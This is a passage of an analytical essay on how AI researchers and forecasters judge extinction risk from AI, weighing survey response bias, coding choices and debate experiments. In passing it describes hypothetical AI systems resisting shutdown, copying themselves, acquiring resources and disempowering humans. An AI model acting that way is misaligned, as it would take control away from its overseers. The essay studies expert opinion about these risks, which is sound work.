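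Grace told the magazine that she could hardly avoid being called an effective altruist unless she denounced the movement. She pointed out that she had written one of the best-known collections of arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, which she called "one of the best pieces" on the subject, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assumed. In AI Impacts' answers to critics, she adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Much of the money went on paying respondents about $50 each to persuade a wider range of people to take part. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then reintroduce it to please funders.

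This is a good reply to the suspicion that AI Impacts rigged the survey, but a weaker one to the suspicion that people who think a lot about extinction will ask a lot about it, even if they are honest. A better way to test the second suspicion is to check whether the survey features that critics disliked made respondents more alarmed.

Dietterich disliked being told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher expects. But only the first question in the table contains that assumption, and it produced less alarm than the other three. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The one version that did specify a cause, losing control of AI, produced the most alarm. So neither the assumption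 nor the lack of a specified cause seems to have inflated the answers, though van Erven could reply that "inability to control" is still too vague to count as a mechanism.

Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to test, because if merely mentioning extinction makes people take it more seriously, all four questions would have that effect and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. But half of the respondents got questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before the survey first mentioned extinction, which should have reduced any impression that the survey was only about catastrophe.

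Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, objected to the choice of conferences. The six venues don't include the main AI ethics conferences, whose participants might well have answered differently. Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the people who answered were junior, or keen to have their voices heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. Keenness is more of a problem, because there is no data on how keen the people who didn't respond were.

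### How much the missing answers could matter

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not respond. This could have caused non-response bias, an error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The maximum possible size of that error can be calculated.

Take 100 of the invited researchers. Fifteen answered, and 47% of those, or about 7 people, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If none of the 85 others would have said the same, the true share is 7%. If all of them would have, it is 92%. In general, when a fraction *r* of people respond and a fraction *s* of those give some answer, the share of everyone who would give it lies between

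*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

With the lower response rate of the 2024 survey, about 10%, the bounds are 5% and 95%.

These bounds are so wide because they are calculated without assuming how non-respondents would have answered. But even the lower bound for 2023 amounts to about 1,300 researchers who had published at leading venues, and non-response cannot explain that number because it counts only people who responded.

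The extreme cases are also very unlikely. The true share would be at the lower bound only if every researcher who would have said 10% or more answered the survey. It is more useful to assume that these researchers were somewhat more likely to answer than others, and calculate the true share from there.

| How many times likelier worried researchers were to answer | Share of worried researchers who answered | Share of other researchers who answered | True share who would say 10% or more |
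|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 15% | 15% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 13% | 37% |
| 2 | 23% | 11% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| 8 | 71% | 9% | 10% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, almost a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more. For that share to be only one in ten, about 70% of worried researchers would have had to answer an email that most recipients ignored.

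The median is more sensitive to who responded. On the question that everyone received, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If those people were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest, fewer than half of all researchers would say 5% or more, so the true median would be lower than the reported one. The survey therefore supports the claim that a large minority of AI researchers see a substantial risk much better than it supports any particular median.

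### Whether worried people were more likely to answer

Nobody knows how opinion about AI risk affected the response rate, but Grace has assembled considerable indirect evidence. She first mentions the 2023 invitation, which described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The opening page of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was equally general. It described the survey as a study of progress in AI, and used the word "risks" in stating that participation carried none. Researchers who wanted to warn about AI risk, or to boycott people who did, would have had to guess that the survey would ask about it.

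Some could have guessed, because they recognised Grace's name or remembered an earlier survey. In 2022 she sent some invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and some with none. Each combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders, though she admits this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues whose authors had not received the earlier surveys, and the new respondents' opinions were similar.

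In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the survey's final page. Grace infers that few people had avoided the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, since such people would also have quit when they reached those questions. But anyone who had already spent ten minutes on a paid survey had a reason to finish it, which weakens the inference. At least one sceptic, Dietterich, read the questions and declined to take part because of them. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who were not taking part to say why. Twelve replied, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions, but this sample is far too small to show how common such reasons are.

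AI Impacts measured how response rates varied with sex and education. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation slightly lowered the survey's estimates of that risk. If opinion affected response about as much as sex did, the true share would be near the 37% in the table.

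When asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents said that this was a particular interest of theirs. Nearly all AI safety researchers would presumably say so, so they made up at most about a tenth of the sample. Even if everyone in that tenth gave a probability of at least 10%, about 41% of the remaining respondents did too. Concern therefore extends well beyond the people who chose to work on AI safety.

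Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people hadn't joined a community worried about AI risk, and they probably didn't take a 15-minute survey to promote a cause they had barely considered.

A critic can also object that people who have barely thought about AI risk aren't qualified to judge it. This is partly fair. Publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't require any view about extinction, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities, but some of them may have thought about it because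 they were already worried. A critic who dismisses the first group as uninformed and the second as self-selected faces Carey's dilemma again. It would be more consistent to treat these answers as good evidence of who is concerned but rather poor evidence of how large the risk is.

Surveys by other teams have also found concern, though somewhat less of it. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which 524 of 2,652 machine learning researchers took part, a higher rate than in 2023. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% probability. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Fewer would probably have agreed if the question had been about extinction, since a catastrophe on that scale needn't kill everyone. The respondents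 were also about 5% of the researchers the survey was aimed at, so they may not be representative.

### What worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% wrote about existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this result as a corrective to surveys like Grace's. It argues that her questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary.

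The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 authors who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They offered no payment. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 surveys that people started. Of the 5,318 completed surveys, the team analysed the 4,260 from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, who made up 4.3% of those invited.

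Grace argues that her survey is much sounder, and compares her 15% response rate with UCL's 4%. This comparison is a little unfair, because her 15% counts everyone who answered anything, and the closest UCL figure is 7.6%. The rates for people who reached the end are 14% and about 5%. She also criticises the UCL team for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys, but AI Impacts removed a larger share of the replies to its own 2024 survey, though it did so because it had invited those people by mistake. Her criticism that UCL doesn't appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias is stronger. Only 3,718 people answered the open question, less than 4% of those invited. On the worst-case calculation, the share of invited researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Anyone who rejects Grace's results because too few people answered therefore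 has to reject UCL's 3% figure as well.

But both surveys can be right, because how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is doesn't determine what worries her most. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will one day end humanity, and be certain that people are already using it to spread lies. Asked what worries her most, she may well name the lies, because they are happening now and she may think she can do something about them. She would be among the 47% in Grace's survey but not the 3% in UCL's. Her colleague might think extinction has a 0.1% chance and worry about it more than anything else because it would be so terrible. He would be in UCL's 3% but not in Grace's 47%.

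AI Impacts found the same order of worries. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. In the 2024 survey the figure was 83%, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios involving powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals or a catastrophe caused by AI. Both teams found that researchers worry more about misinformation than about rogue AI, but they publicised different questions.

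Even so, the 3% is a problem for people who quote the probabilities. If someone really believes there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity, it is strange that something else about AI worries her more. If everyone in UCL's 3% would also have said 10% or more, and the two samples held similar views, then only about one in fourteen of the people who see such a large risk worry about it most. Perhaps people find it hard to worry about events that are remote and have never happened. Or perhaps many of them gave a probability only because they were answering a survey, and hardly thought about it before or since. The second explanation fits the large number who said they had given the subject little thought.

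The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, the team refined them into 51 codes, and each answer could receive up to three. The team coded 3.4% of answers as "existential risk". It had separate codes for alignment and control, meaning worries about whether AI will serve human interests and remain under human control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent whose answer was coded as disempowerment predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is very close to what Grace asked about. If no answer received more than one of these five codes, together they cover 12% of answers, more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%.

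Adding all these categories together would overstate concern about catastrophe, because some of the answers had little to do with it. One respondent counted under "advanced AI" wrote only that the most interesting one was AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Answers about how people use AI can be combined too, and nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group was worried about control or alignment. On any reasonable grouping, most researchers' greatest worry is what people will do with AI.

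### Industry, universities and belief in AGI

The UCL survey also helps test the claim that insiders are paid not to worry. If salaries suppressed fear, researchers at companies should mention existential risk less often than those at universities, but Karanam reports that 3% of each group mentioned it. When AI Impacts made a similar comparison in 2023, the median estimate of extinction risk was at least 5% in both industry and academia.

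Company researchers differed from university researchers on other questions. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as one would expect if their interests affected their judgement. About 2% of university researchers named environmental damage as their greatest worry, and almost no company researchers did. But company researchers were more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%), although hype helps their employers raise money, and about jobs (9% against 7%). These differences are small, and more than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. People may also choose their employer according to what they already believe, so even a large difference wouldn't prove that the salary caused it.

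Researchers' expectations about AGI made more difference than their type of employer. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining it, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Unsurprisingly, people who don't expect AGI worry less about it, which suggests that much of the disagreement about AI risk is about what AI will be able to do. That is the part of the question where AI researchers have the best claim to expertise.

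People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Believing that their field will soon produce something very powerful seems to make researchers both more enthusiastic and more fearful. This somewhat supports the charge that insiders overrate their technology, since someone who overrated AI would have both reactions, though someone who judged it correctly might have them too.

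O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than the public debate suggests, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. They also call the worries of AI safety researchers speculative and recommend that policymakers concentrate on harms that already concern the public. If AI Impacts' background is a reason to examine its questions carefully, these positions are a reason to do the same with UCL's codes.

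Both teams finished collecting answers before 2025, and the newer evidence is thinner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside those from AI Impacts. In early October 2026, after the summer's incidents, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all. The poll can't show whether the incidents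 changed anyone's mind, because it was small and no earlier poll had included the same question.

### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if working on AI made people gloomy about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The UCL team found a similar gap when they compared their results with a British survey from 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI couldn't improve people's lives, while 36% of the public didn't expect it to.

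The two groups were much closer on harms. Both chose disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three. Worse customer service came fourth for the public.

AI scientists can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still be seriously concerned about its risks. In a 2025 study, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public about both. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. So scientists differ from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI. Only about 8% of the scientists invited took part, so, as with the other surveys, those who responded may not be representative.

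None of these three comparisons covered extinction. The polling company Public First did ask the public about it in September 2026, in a survey of more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for the news organisation Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that on average 12% thought it almost certainly would. The poll took place during a wave of alarming news, and "moderate" isn't a number, so the results can't show whether the public fears extinction more than AI researchers do. But most of these people have never worked in computing, so professional bias can't explain their worry.

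## What happens when people study the other side's arguments

People who worry about AI risk often say that sceptics haven't met the arguments. If that is the only reason they disagree, sceptics who study the arguments should become more worried. Critics say that concerned people have spent too long among others who agree with them. If so, a few weeks with well-prepared sceptics should make concerned people less worried. Researchers have tested versions of both predictions, in experiments ranging from a five-minute reading to two months of debate.

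### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Severin Field ran the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* during a summer fellowship at ERA:AI in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part.

Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Another was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's case for AI risk relies heavily on this idea, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

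The paper's abstract overstates the ignorance by giving 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it "well" or "a fair amount". Another 16% must have known it a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

Researchers who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring that shows that familiarity with the term is associated with only about 5% of the variation in agreement, so you can't predict much about how worried a researcher is from how well she knows the term.

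Some of the differences look larger as percentages. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

AI safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms than other respondents, which gives a little support to the charge that worried people don't understand the technology. But the quiz was narrow, and even among the academics, 44% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard machine learning tool. AI research has so many branches that a gap in someone's vocabulary doesn't prove much about their competence, whichever side they are on.

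### Whether knowledge or concern comes first

The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about AI risk doesn't show which led to the other. Researchers may learn the idea, find it convincing and start to worry, or they may start to worry for some other reason and pick up the vocabulary as they read about AI risk. Similarly, people who can explain the offside rule like football more than people who can't, but teaching someone the rule seldom turns them into a fan. Most people who know the rule learned it because they already liked football.

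Most of Field's result may also come from a handful of people. The percentages given for respondents' occupations are consistent with eight AI safety researchers in a group of 86, and the safety researchers' average answers are consistent with a group of seven. Most of these safety researchers had attended the fellowship that funded the study. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they disagreed far more strongly than any other group. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

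A rough calculation shows how much seven such people can do. Suppose that, among everyone else, knowing the term had nothing to do with concern. The correlation in the whole sample would then come only from the difference between the safety researchers and the rest, and would be

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (gap in familiarity × gap in agreement) / (spread of familiarity × spread of agreement),

where *p* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, about 8%, and each spread is a standard deviation. The gap in agreement is about −1.7 points and its spread is 1.2. Familiarity ran from 0 to 4, with a spread of roughly 1.3. If the safety researchers knew the term "a fair amount", the gap in familiarity is about 1.8 points and the correlation comes to −0.15. If they all knew it "well", the gap is 2.9 points and the correlation is −0.24. Field found −0.23. So the result may show little more than that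 AI safety researchers know the language of AI safety and worry about AI, and nobody doubted either. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether anything is left.

Respondents also did not divide neatly into two camps. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may have held the coherent view that the risks deserve attention but other people exaggerate them.

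### A short reading

An experiment can separate the two directions of causation, because the experimenter decides who learns what. Field's respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, summarised the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of what AI might do within a few years. The fourth, a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline.

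Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant, and which passage people had read made no clear difference. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. One reader complained about passages that "extrapolate naively from a graph", and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is weak evidence that arguments don't work. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Their answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so two groups' average final answers would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale to be significantly different. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but could still easily have missed a shift of a few tenths of a point. The reading also took less than five minutes,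 and people who change their minds about climate change or God rarely do so that quickly, even when reading plays a part.

The choice of passage may matter as well. In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, 28 machine learning researchers rated several introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical ones aimed at their own field to philosophical ones. They may understand technical writing better, or they may trust people who write as they do. But preferring a text does not mean that it changed their minds about extinction.

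### An hour of conversation

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tried a more thorough approach than a reading and interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences the year before. The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety. This should have reduced self-selection by opinion, although Gates acknowledged that few people replied and that those who did were probably friendlier than average. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes.

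Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who gave an opinion, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. This is an instrumental convergence argument, though it wasn't presented under that name. Of the 91 who responded, 55 accepted it at some point. The most common reasons for rejecting it were that designers wouldn't build a system that way, or that people would be supervising it.

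Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. They were modestly more likely than the others to accept the argument about designers' intentions. Among the researchers who had never heard of alignment, thirty, or more than half, also accepted the argument. Their agreement can't be explained by their having joined a worried community and absorbed its opinions. But some interviewees may have called the argument valid to be agreeable, and someone who accepts that a problem is dangerous in principle can still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Gates's coding was also generous, since it counted anyone who had ever said "valid", even if they also objected.

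Gates asked 58 interviewees whether the conversation had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. The share among all interviewees was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

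These answers suggest that an hour of conversation can have more effect than a page of text. But the question was whether beliefs had changed, so a researcher who came away taking the worries less seriously could also have answered yes. Researchers who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%). None of the 12 who did something new had told Gates that they were interested in working on alignment. So the interviews plainly made an impression, but it is unclear whether they made people more concerned. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to know how many researchers would have changed their views anyway during those months.

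### An evening at Harvard

A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did record the direction of change. The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026 answered the same questions about AI risk before and after it. The speaker was Nate Soares of MIRI, who had sat on the panel at Google in 2015 and had since co-written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions for about 50, including objections that the moderator, Greg Kestin, had collected beforehand. Kestin and Soares wrote the study together.

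Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 6 lowered it, and 54 didn't change it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is consistent with arguments having the most effect on people who haven't heard them before, but two experts are too few to show that experts tend to become less worried.

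The same shift could also occur if newcomers tend to move towards the speaker's view, whatever it is. To test this, someone would have to have an equally able sceptic address another audience and see whether its newcomers became less worried. Some of the audience may also have felt they were expected to give higher answers after a talk about extinction, even though the poll was anonymous. These newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they are a poor guide to sceptics who would have stayed at home.

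One detail of the study goes against Field's explanation of scepticism. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew less. But perhaps the only newcomers who come to such events are already worried, which could hide a connection between knowledge and worry among people in general.

### Two months of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough attempt to make the two sides understand each other. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design and carry out a study to find out what divides them. A forecasting tournament the year before had left participants far apart on AI risk, and the organisers wanted to test a suggestion, made by Scott Alexander among others, that many of them had never properly absorbed the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported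 the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. All 11 had put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for explaining their reasons well. The concerned people were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

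The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with a member of the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view before looking for questions that might settle the disagreement. Moderators sat in on most of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

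Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The organisers defined this strictly, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems take control and billions of people live on under them would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
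|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth. Almost all of that came from the concerned group, whose estimates started much higher and so had more room to fall. Measured in log-odds, which give more weight to changes in small probabilities, the gap shrank by only about 8%. The typical concerned participant thought a catastrophe was 250 times as likely as the typical sceptic did at the start, and about 170 times as likely at the end.

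Even this small convergence came partly from outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six credited the way governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Another had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI that leaves people alive, which is hardly a reason to relax. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth also went up, but only to correct a typing error.)

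### Whether the two groups understood each other

At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. Participants described their opponents' case much as the opponents did themselves. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics knew that concerned participants were impressed by the speed of recent progress, thought alignment a hard technical problem, and expected competition to make AI companies careless.

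Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or hadn't understood each other's arguments. That seems about right, since a person can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, an argument that doesn't clearly appear in the list of the concerned group's summaries. Timing was one of the largest differences between the groups.

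Dylan Matthews, whose article had started the argument in 2015, reported on the project and concluded that neither unequal information nor a lack of exposure to other views explains the disagreement, because if either did, so much exposure would have changed people's views more. This is a fair conclusion about these 22 people, but it is less secure for sceptics in general. The organisers recruited their sceptics from people whose estimates were still below 1% in a tournament that had already rewarded participants for persuading one another, so anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would have been less likely to be in the group. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might respond differently to 80 hours of study.

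The project was a weaker test of the concerned group, who spent less than half as long on it and didn't get a matching course of sceptical reading. Still, they spent about 30 hours on the project, where they faced capable critics, and half of those who became less worried attributed the change to the news. That counts against the idea that such people hold their view only because nobody has challenged it. But self-selection may still have affected the group, since people who joined a field because they were already worried could also go through two months of debate without changing their views much.

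### The questions that divided them

The organisers hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The answer to a good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. If AI killed a million people next year, almost every sceptic would change their mind, but sceptics think this so unlikely that they would expect to learn very little from seeing whether it happens. So the organisers looked for questions that would shift people's estimates most *on average*, and preferred ones whose answers would be known by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

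Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how a good question might move a concerned person who starts out thinking the catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. If it is, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it isn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe would happen.

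One of the strongest questions was whether, before 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them, so a yes would worry them. A no would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have progressed for several more years without those abilities appearing. Either answer should therefore bring the two sides slightly closer. For the median pair of opponents, the organisers expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

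Most of the other good questions mattered to only one side. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies, and whether AI systems would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were a poor crux for both sides. This helps to explain why such debates make so little progress. Each side tends to offer evidence that would persuade its own members, and the other side can accept that evidence without changing its view.

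The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a bad outcome within the next thousand years, which included large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

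These forecasts don't show that the two groups disagreed only about the date. A thousand-year forecast is close to guesswork, as several participants said, and the longer list of bad outcomes includes people misusing AI, which can happen without a rogue system. The gap also didn't depend on whether a few people might survive. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's rose to 32%.

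### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that have little to do with computers. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, which made it unlikely that humanity would disappear within a lifetime. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought that the less intelligent species usually fares badly. Both patterns are real, but the two groups disagree about which one applies to AI, and 80 hours of reading about AI may not help much to settle that.

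They also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with several steps and no direct evidence. Sceptics thought that such arguments have a poor record, while concerned participants were more willing to act on them. This looks like the contrast between Steinhardt's engineers and philosophers, but most of the sceptics here were superforecasters, so people can come to distrust long arguments without having built an AI system. An INSEAD working paper, *Why They Disagree*, classifies the premises in podcast debates about AI risk as definitional, factual, causal or moral, and notes that the divisions persist even though both sides want to avoid a catastrophe and to see AI benefit humanity. Participants in the collaboration likewise differed far more over what would happen than over what would be bad.

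Some of the people the organisers called sceptics would not count as sceptics by the usual test, which is whether they think AI risk deserves priority now. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. A critic who cites the 0.12% median as proof that careful forecasters see nothing to worry about therefore leaves out what some of them said.

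For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Participants might simply conform to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had come to light. If so, both groups held views that some people's opinions could change. But each participant had just spent two months learning that 11 intelligent, well-informed people disagreed with them, and few had moved far in response. They had evidently decided whose judgement to trust before the debate began, and it gave them little reason to reconsider.

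## What forecasting records and recent events show

Checking past forecasts against what happened is a way to compare worried people with sceptics without first deciding whose profession to trust. It can also test a charge of bias, provided the critic has said what pattern the bias should produce in the forecasts.

### Forecasts of human-level AI since 1950

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people who forecast human-level AI expect it near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. If he was right, such forecasts reflect a fear of death and are poor evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

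In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the claim that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, such as the middle of a range or the year by which the forecaster gave human-level AI a 50% chance. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put human-level AI within five years of that date. If forecasters had picked dates evenly from the sixty years around their expected deaths, about 17% would have fallen in that window by chance, so the claim has almost no support.

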